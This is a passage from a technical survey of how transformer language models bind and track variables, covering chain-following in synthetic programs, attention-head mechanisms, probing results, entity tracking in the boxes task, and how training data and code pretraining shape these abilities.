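In the first phase, the model had learned only that the answer is a digit. Guessing randomly among the ten digits would score 10%, so the model was barely using the program.

The shortcut in the second phase works because long chains tend to start early in the program. The first line always assigns a digit, since there is no earlier variable to refer to, and a chain that begins there has more lines after it that can extend it. Accuracy exceeded 90% when the answer was on line 1 and reached about 65% when it was on line 2. The model did worst on one-hop questions, whose answers can be on any line.

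Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases. In another run, Wu and colleagues left 10% of the variable-number combinations out of training. The model learned just as well, so it had not simply memorized which letters go with which digits.

The model kept using the shortcut after it learned to follow chains. Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the queried chain, then copied activations from this altered run into the original one. When the answer was on line 1 and at least two hops away, after layer 1 the number had already moved to the colon at the end of the question, long before the model could have followed the chain. Replacing the colon's vector at layer 2 made the model output the new number more than 80% of the time for answers on line 1, and this held until the end of training.

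Tests on unfamiliar programs also suggest that the model does not use one general method in every case. It stayed accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A general method should not fail on line 1 in particular.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the final mechanism builds on the early shortcuts and overrides them when necessary. This describes line 1 well, but the shortcut for line 2 lost its influence after the early phase, so the model seems to have kept one shortcut and replaced the other. The experiments also don't show that chain-following needed the shortcut to develop, and the two may just coexist.

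### How the number reaches the question

When the answer is not on one of the first two lines, the number travels down the chain. Wu and colleagues traced it by replacing the residual stream at one token and layer at a time, and then the output of one head at a time. Applied to the example, their account runs as follows:

| Heads | Where the number 3 moves |
|---|---|
| 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 | From "3" on line 3 to "a" on line 4 |
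| 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 | From "a" on line 4 to "b" on line 6 |
| None singled out | To "c" in the question, by layer 10 |
| 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 | To the final colon, where the model answers |

In this notation, head 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6. The heads in the second row also handle the next hop in a longer chain. Head 8.3 contributes to both hops, which suggests that the model represents a variable's value in much the same way on each line and can reuse a head across hops.

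The account is less complete for four-hop questions. The model almost always answered them correctly, but the effect of replacing the number disappeared after the second line of the chain. The number may take several routes at once in these programs, so that changing any single token is not enough.

Wu and colleagues compare the residual stream to a computer's addressable memory, where a program finds a stored value by its address. In the example, this would work like a lookback. The token "3" on line 3 would hold the name "a" as the address and the number 3 as the payload. A head at line 4 could then search for "a" and copy the number.

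To find where these two pieces of information are located, they took the vectors at the right-hand side of each assignment in the chain and reduced them to 256 principal components. They then trained one classifier to predict the number on the right and another to predict the variable name on the left, with a penalty that made each rely on few components. The first classifier used 10 components and the second used 26. Swapping only the number components between programs had the intended effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87.08% of the time, which is causal evidence that the model uses both pieces of information.

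A smaller model provides more direct evidence that heads match names. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on problems such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19, where the answer is 36. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it and takes in its name, while the equals sign at the end takes in the names or numbers to be added. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose name matches. Exoo and colleagues found from the weights that the attention score is highest when the two names are the same. These problems need only one hop, so they don't show how a model repeats the lookup.

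The larger model doesn't seem to keep a full table of variables and their values as it reads. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read such a table at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes gave the right value for 30.87% of the assigned variables and the right table for 8.90% of the lines. A probe that got the table right only after the first line, when it has a single entry, would score 1/16, or about 6%. The model could still store the table across many tokens, which a probe on one vector would miss. The memory account predicts this, since each value would stay at its own line until the model looks it up from a later one.

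### Longer chains and more distractors

The model lost almost no accuracy as chains grew within the range it was trained on. It also did well on chains of up to 13 hops, as long as the answer was not on one of the first two lines. This is surprising, because a number that moves one line per layer could not cover 13 hops in 12 layers. The model may be able to skip lines, but long chains may also make the test easier. If the programs still had 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would leave only three lines for distractors, so the model would have few wrong numbers to choose from.

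Pretrained models do much worse. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested 13 base models on programs with three equally long chains, each starting from a word such as "apple". The model had to choose between the three words, so guessing would score 33%. The table shows accuracy for five of the models by the number of lines in the chain.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
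|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98% | 50% | 41% | 29% | 30% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 81% | 49% | 32% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 83% | 54% | 41% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 69% | 46% | 36% |
| OLMo-3-32B | 100% | 99% | 68% | 43% | 39% | 34% |

The longest chain that a model could follow with 80% accuracy was 4.0 lines for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 292 billion parameters, and ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines for the other models. At eight lines, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy was close to chance. All these models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

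Pretrained models also seem to follow the chain differently from Wu and colleagues' model, in which the number moves from line to line. In Qwen3-8B, the word at the start of the chain stays at its own token until about layer 32 of 36, whether the chain has one line or four. Jin and colleagues found this by changing the word and then restoring the original activations at one token at a time. Information about which chain each line belongs to spreads earlier. A probe could read this information for the first four lines by layer 17, but no further lines became readable after that layer. At the question, the model can follow one or two more references, and a late layer then copies the word. The model thus finds the right place before it fetches the content, as in the binding and answer lookbacks.

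Qwen3-8B has enough layers to continue, but by default it stops. Jin and colleagues changed this with a very small addition at the input to layer 14:

h ← s h + B A h

Here h is a token's residual stream vector, s is a single number, and A and B are matrices that pass information through only eight dimensions. Training only these 65,537 parameters, on two-chain programs of up to 20 lines, raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99.0%.

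The addition works on each token separately, so the model's existing attention heads must carry information from one line to another. With the addition in place, the probe could read the chain up to line 5 after layer 16, line 9 after layer 20 and line 16 after layer 22, while the heads attended to lines further and further up the chain.

Interventions confirmed that the model relies on these links. When Jin and colleagues blocked attention in layers 14 to 22 from each line to the line that defined its variable, accuracy on chains of 6, 8 and 12 lines fell to between 48% and 55%, about the same as guessing between two chains. Blocking the same attention in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% or higher.

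The order of the lines and the number of distractor chains still matter, as these results for Qwen3-8B show:

| Program | 8 lines, original | 8 lines, with addition | 16 lines, original | 16 lines, with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chains, in step | 44.5% | 100.0% | 15.5% | 98.5% |
| Two chains, randomly mixed | 44.0% | 95.0% | 21.5% | 82.0% |
| Three chains, in step | 15.5% | 83.5% | 8.0% | 58.0% |

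"In step" means that the program gives the first line of every chain, then the second line of every chain, and so on. The model could score below 50% with two chains here because it had to rank the right word above every other word in its vocabulary. Adding a third chain lowered the score the most, even with the addition, but the addition was trained only on programs with two chains.

The improvement shows that a model can answer wrongly even when it has suitable heads and layers. Prakash and colleagues found something similar in the boxes task, where fine-tuning made existing heads more effective. But the addition was trained on this exact kind of program, so the result doesn't mean that Qwen3-8B can follow long chains in ordinary use.

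### Variables in real code

Real programs contain loops, functions and meaningful names, so a model can often guess what a variable holds without following any assignments. The main studies of such code also test narrower abilities. They test whether a model can tell which variable belongs in a gap or what a variable is for, while Wu and colleagues tested whether it can trace a value through several lines.

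Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, hid one use of a variable in real Python and JavaScript code and asked the model to fill it in. For example, "return a + b" became "return a +" followed by a gap. They looked for heads that attend from a variable's use to its definition, and found that a small number of heads did most of this. They then masked the eight strongest, and compared the effect with masking eight random heads:

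| Model and language | No masking | Eight strongest heads masked | Eight random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

This is causal evidence that the heads help, and the pattern is the same in both languages. But the models kept most of their accuracy without these heads, so other heads must also contribute, or the models must often be able to infer the answer from the surrounding code. For Llama on Python, random masking lowered accuracy more than half as much as masking these heads did.

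Training these heads to attend to definitions also improved the scores, by at most 4 points over the original model. This gain was more than twice that of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. A method that made attention more concentrated, without specifying where the definitions were, achieved more than half of the gain.

Zhao and Du's other evidence about variables in pretrained models is correlational. In Pythia-1.4B, some heads attend from a variable to the one before it in chains such as a = 42, b = a, but Zhao and Du did not test whether the model's output depends on those heads. In a Qwen2.5 model, the vectors for the 26 letters form separate clusters. They took these vectors at the letter tokens, so the clusters may reflect only which letter is at that position. The name subspace that Wu and colleagues found is more informative because, at a token on the right side of an assignment,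 it encodes the name of the variable on the left.

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, studied what variables are for, using eleven roles from research on how people understand programs. For example, a "gatherer" accumulates values, as a running total does, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value seen so far. They wrote rules to label the roles automatically and applied them to 126,926 files in five programming languages. When they checked the rules against human judgments of 660 variables, 85.5% of the roles the rules assigned were correct, but the rules found only 67.8% of the roles people had identified.

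Probes on five models ranked a variable with a given role above one without it about 91% of the time, and replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered this by less than 2 percentage points. Vasson and colleagues also edited code so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original above the edited version 81–88% of the time, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the text of the code. But the probes still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role, so they seem to rely partly on features that often accompany a role without defining it.

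The probes could hardly tell the original code from the edited code at the variable's own name (50–59% accuracy in one of the layers tested), but they were right 79–92% of the time at the end of the statement. In a line such as "total = total + x", the first "total" comes before the expression that makes it a running total, so its vector can't reflect that expression.

Vasson and colleagues found much less evidence that the models use the information these probes can decode. They added or removed directions associated with a role while Gemma models wrote short programs. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a direction produced the missing role at most 19% of the time. In Gemma 3 12B, removing directions eliminated the role in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs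 passed their tests, so the intervention may mostly have damaged the model's ability to write code. Across the models, these interventions did not change roles in programs that still worked clearly more often than random directions did.

A single autoencoder feature also identified roles much less accurately than a probe on the whole vector, so the interventions may have changed the wrong directions. Their weak effects are therefore not good evidence that models ignore roles.

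In simpler programs, too, a probe can read information that the model can't yet use. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. At each layer, they trained a probe to read the answer from the last token. They also copied that token's vector into a prompt without the code, to test whether the remaining layers could produce the answer from it. On average, the probe succeeded 10.7 layers earlier than the copying test, a gap of more than a third of the model's depth. A probe that finds a variable's value in an early layer may therefore be reading something that the later layers can't yet turn into an answer.

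Models can also follow misleading names and comments instead of the code. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 sets of Python functions with conflicts such as a comment that mentions even numbers above code that selects odd ones. All four models they tested often predicted the output that the words suggested. Interchange interventions showed that the conflicting words or code affected the answer first at their own tokens, then at a few tokens in between, and finally at the end of the prompt. The researchers kept only examples that misled at least one of the models, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary code. It can't happen in Wu and colleagues' programs, because the variables are named with letters, which give no hint of their values.

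## What makes binding mechanisms appear during training

The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained had to look up each variable, because the same letter held a different value in every program. Where the same words usually go together, a network could memorize the pairings instead of using reusable tags. To learn what favors one solution over the other, researchers have compared released models and trained new networks under controlled conditions. Only the controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but they use much smaller networks and much simpler data.

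### From tokens to abstract roles and back

Much of this work builds on an abstract rule task from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). The model is given groups of random tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. With ordinary words, a text might read "lamp river lamp, stone cup stone, door leaf". The rule is ABA, so the next word is "door". Nothing in training links "door" to role A, so the model has to work out the roles from the text. After two complete examples, Llama-3.1-70B was right 95% of the time.

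Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention heads do this in turn:

| Heads | Where they act | Where they attend | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers | The third word of each complete example | The earlier copy of that word | Its role, A or B |
| Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers | The end of the text | The third words of the complete examples | The role of the missing word |
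| Retrieval heads, in late layers | The end of the text | The word with that role in the last example | The word itself |

The symbol abstraction heads turn a particular word into a role. At the second "lamp", such a head's query matches the key at the first "lamp", but the value it copies contains the first word's place in the example instead of the word:

output at the third word ≈ Σⱼ weight(3, j) · pⱼ

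Here pⱼ stands for place j. The output is therefore about the same for "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone".

The retrieval step resembles a lookback, with role A as the pointer and "door" as the payload. It works only if "door" is already marked as role A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds this mark to the word's vector, as in Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs, but they didn't test this assumption.

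To find heads that carry roles, they patched activations between pairs of texts like these:

- **ABA:** lamp river lamp, stone cup stone, door leaf
- **ABB:** river lamp lamp, cup stone stone, leaf door

The right answer to both the ABA and ABB texts is "door", and the third word of each complete example is also the same in both. If a head carries the role, patching its output from the ABB text into the ABA text should make the model answer "leaf", which is wrong in both. Patching had this effect in early layers at the third words and in middle layers at the end of the text. A second test, for heads that carry the word itself, kept the rule and exchanged the last two words. Those patches worked in later layers at the end of the text.

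The roles were mostly abstract. A classifier trained on the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads distinguished ABA from ABB with over 98% accuracy in texts made of new tokens, but the outputs also retained some information about the particular tokens. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers reduced it to zero only when almost no heads were left.

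Yang and colleagues found all three kinds of heads in every Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 model they tested. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task, and the study found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may need a certain amount of training data or a certain model size. The evidence is only a correlation across released models, as is the evidence for the gap in binding capacity between Pythia and newer models. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 has 2 billion. The two models also differ in data, tokenizer and architecture, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

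This circuit must come from training rather than from the examples in the prompt. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found it in three model families well before the models had seen enough examples to answer reliably. Patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one.

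### Varying the training data

Li and Webb ran the most direct test of what produces binding mechanisms. They trained networks from scratch on prompts containing one complete example of an ABA or ABB pattern and the first two tokens of another. Most of the networks used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters.

These networks developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. Instead, they stored the two candidate answers in separate subspaces and gradually rotated them, depending on the rule, until the right one was in position for output. The study therefore covers only part of the mechanism Yang and colleagues found in large models.

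Li and Webb tested whether a network used an abstract role by applying a mean intervention to the third token, replacing the average activation for one rule with the average for the other at every layer. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer that the other rule requires. The table shows how this rate changed with the diversity of the training data.

| What varied | Least diverse data | Most diverse data |
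|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct training prompts | 200: about 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Share of tokens restricted to one role | All: about 0% | None: 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The vocabulary result is the most informative because the network trained on 100 tokens could answer new prompts, but at first did so without a role that the intervention could change. The networks trained on few prompts failed on new prompts altogether, so their low flip rate is weak evidence of how a working solution operates. The comparison of two rules with ten also changed the length of the rules, from three tokens each to five, as in ABABA.

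If a token has only one role during training, a network can learn to infer the role from the token's identity. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the roles after training. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed if every token had been restricted to one role, but those with larger vocabularies still followed the rule. Perhaps comparing tokens is easier to learn than memorizing roles for thousands of them.

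Li and Webb measured most flip rates when accuracy first reached 95%. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had stopped improving. A network can thus learn a working shortcut before the abstract solution, as the networks trained on programs did, and accuracy alone doesn't show when the change happens.

A smaller network can develop abstract roles sooner than a larger one. With 50 tokens, a two-layer network with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task, while the 12-layer network was still at 0%. The larger network had solved the task much sooner, apparently because it could learn a statistical shortcut that was beyond the smaller one. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also found that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template. So the weak results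 for GPT-2 don't show that these mechanisms require a large network.

Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might help with abstract roles. The flip rate stayed at 100% when the MLPs had separate weights for each position, and when queries, keys and values came from the same matrix. It averaged about 90% when a small network replaced the usual comparison between queries and keys. A plain network without attention also had a 100% flip rate, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

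They conclude that diverse data matters more than architecture. This holds for their task, but the network without attention always received the same kind of information in the same place, so it could, for instance, learn fixed connections from the first input slot to the output. In ordinary text, a name and its attribute can be almost anywhere, and attention lets a transformer find them.

### A binding test with two pairs

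In a second task, Li and Webb tested binding directly. Each sequence contained two entity–attribute pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", to which the answer is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens. The test had three steps:

1. Average the activations at the query over many sequences that ask about the first entity, and over many that ask about the second. This gives two ID vectors, m₀ and m₁.
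2. Take a query about an entity that was not used to compute the averages. If it belongs to the first pair, subtract m₀ and add m₁. If it belongs to the second, do the reverse.
3. Count a flip if the network now gives the other entity's attribute.

In the example, the query "Bob" would receive m₀ instead of m₁, and the answer should change to "friendly". Because the averages came from other entities, that change can't depend on a vector specific to Bob.

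The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with every larger one. Five tokens allow at most 800 sequences, few enough to memorize. The largest vocabulary, about 20,000 tokens, allows roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ sequences, and the network saw 5 million. Restricting each token to one role, entity or attribute, lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%.

That restriction makes the data more like ordinary language, where "Alice" is almost always a person and "tall" almost never is. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in models trained on ordinary language, so separate roles for names and attributes evidently don't prevent binding IDs from forming. The flip rate may also be lower because of how it was tested. In the bias experiments, Li and Webb measured flips on prompts with the roles reversed, so a network could fail just because it had never seen an attribute used as an entity.

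Every sequence in these experiments had a new pairing of entity and attribute, so memorized pairings were never useful. Training networks on data in which Alice is tall 0%, 50% or 90% of the time would show more directly when reusable tags replace memorized pairings.

The test also doesn't establish that the entity and its attribute share a tag, because it changed activations only at the query. Li and Webb also swapped the order of the pairs while keeping the answer the same. Patching between the two versions identified two first-layer heads that carried "first pair" or "second pair" to the query. Because the two pairs were always in the same places, this code could represent either the pair's rank or its exact position in the sequence. In the network without attention, the intervention changed the whole hidden state, so a 100% flip rate there is weaker evidence for a tag on any particular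 item.

### Words the network has never seen

Li and Webb excluded some entities from the averages, but a harder test is to use words that never appeared in training. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) did this with logic problems such as "If A then B. Facts: A. Query: B?" They trained 10-layer transformers to write out the reasoning and the answer, using between 150 and 9,600 variable names, then tested them with 100 new names.

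Even with diverse training data, the standard transformer failed if even one name in a problem was new, because it had learned never to output tokens that were unused in training. Lazić and colleagues added heads that copy a token's input vector directly to the output. Models with these heads could handle one new name if they were trained on enough names, but only the model trained on 9,600 names kept this ability as training continued. None could solve problems in which every name was new.

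The remaining difficulty was that the new names had become almost identical to the model. A model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and in these models the same vector represents the token in the input and scores it as a possible output. Suppose that tokens i and j never appear in training and have vectors Wᵢ and Wⱼ. Lazić and colleagues prove that after one step of gradient descent,

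new distance between Wᵢ and Wⱼ ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, r is an upper bound on the length of the model's final activations, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token. As the model learns that these tokens never occur, p approaches zero. Once r²p is less than λ, every step brings the vectors closer together. The penalty can't be the full explanation, because the vectors also became similar in models trained without it and with a different optimizer from the one in the proof.

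Freezing all the token vectors at their random starting values prevented the collapse and let the models generalize to problems in which every name was new. Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked if the model had the copying heads or enough training names. The copying heads raised accuracy or reduced the number of names needed. Architecture therefore matters more for new words than Li and Webb's results suggest.

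Google's Gemma 3 models have the same problem with their 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity was 0.78 between reserved tokens and 0.09 between ordinary ones. In the larger models, it was 0.23 to 0.33 for reserved tokens and 0.01 to 0.03 for ordinary ones. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with reserved tokens as names, but fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives.

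Training can also discourage models from learning fixed meanings by changing what every token stands for in each sequence. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic of this kind in *In-Context Algebra* (2025). The models became almost perfectly accurate and could handle algebraic systems that were not in the training data. One attention head copied answers from equations with the same two terms in the opposite order, while other mechanisms recognized the element that leaves others unchanged or ruled out impossible answers. Changing the meanings thus favored general methods, but the task determined which ones the models learned.

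### Code as training data

Computer code has many of the properties that these experiments introduced artificially, since programs constantly reuse names for new values. Kim and Schuster suggested in 2023 that training on code might explain why GPT-3.5 could track the contents of boxes while GPT-3 mostly could not, but OpenAI had disclosed too little about the two models for them to test this.

A year later, in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal compared open models with versions trained further on code. They used the boxes task with two worked examples and forced every answer into the right format. The table shows accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box.

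| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 77% | 25% | 16% | 13% |
| Code Llama 13B | 96% | 61% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 2 70B | 99% | 72% | 44% | 31% |
| Code Llama 70B | 99% | 77% | 54% | 47% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 72% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97% | 58% | 34% | 24% |
| Gemma 7B | 96% | 46% | 14% | 9% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 91% | 54% | 22% | 14% |
| Random objects mentioned with the box | 41% | 18% | 13% | 12% |

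The code-trained versions did better on boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were small for Gemma and for Llama 2 7B, which is not in the table. Llama 2 13B and DeepSeek also improved on boxes that nothing had affected, so code training improved something besides the tracking of changes. The results for the 70B models are clearer because both versions were almost perfect on the unaffected boxes.

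Further training on mathematics brought little or no consistent benefit. Llemma 34B, trained on mathematics after code, was right about 48% of the time on changed boxes, compared with 45% for Code Llama 34B. Mistral usually got worse after mathematics training. The arithmetic-trained FLoat, which had done well on boxes without operations, scored 6% on changed boxes and the original LLaMA-7B scored 4%, both below the random baseline.

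Training models to follow instructions generally helped those without extra code training, especially small ones. For example, Llama 2 7B's accuracy after one operation rose from 5% to 36%. The effect on code-trained models was mixed. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy fell from 58% to 55%, while Code Llama 70B's rose from 77% to 83%.

These matched pairs are better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, but they don't isolate the effect of code. Code Llama's extra training used 500 billion tokens and DeepSeek-Coder's used 2 trillion, and neither pair includes a third model trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text. The mathematics datasets also differed in size and format, and some were far smaller than the code datasets.

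*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, 2024) provides the missing kind of control by training models from scratch on different mixtures of code and language, holding either the total amount of data or the amount of language constant. More code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with structured output, such as translating sentences into logical forms, but it could also harm performance on tasks about grammar and knowledge of the world. This shows that code can improve performance on some structured tasks, but testing whether it also improves entity tracking still requires the same comparison on the boxes task.

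A later experiment suggests that changing the form of the data can't overcome every limit of the architecture. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* turned chains of permutations into records of a programming session, in which commands change variables and occasionally print their values. Models had to predict the next token, as in ordinary pretraining. Linear recurrent networks designed to carry a state forward did very well, but transformers still failed. Li and colleagues had more success with transformers. They could steer the models toward either tracking method by adding an intermediate training task that encouraged or suppressed shortcuts.
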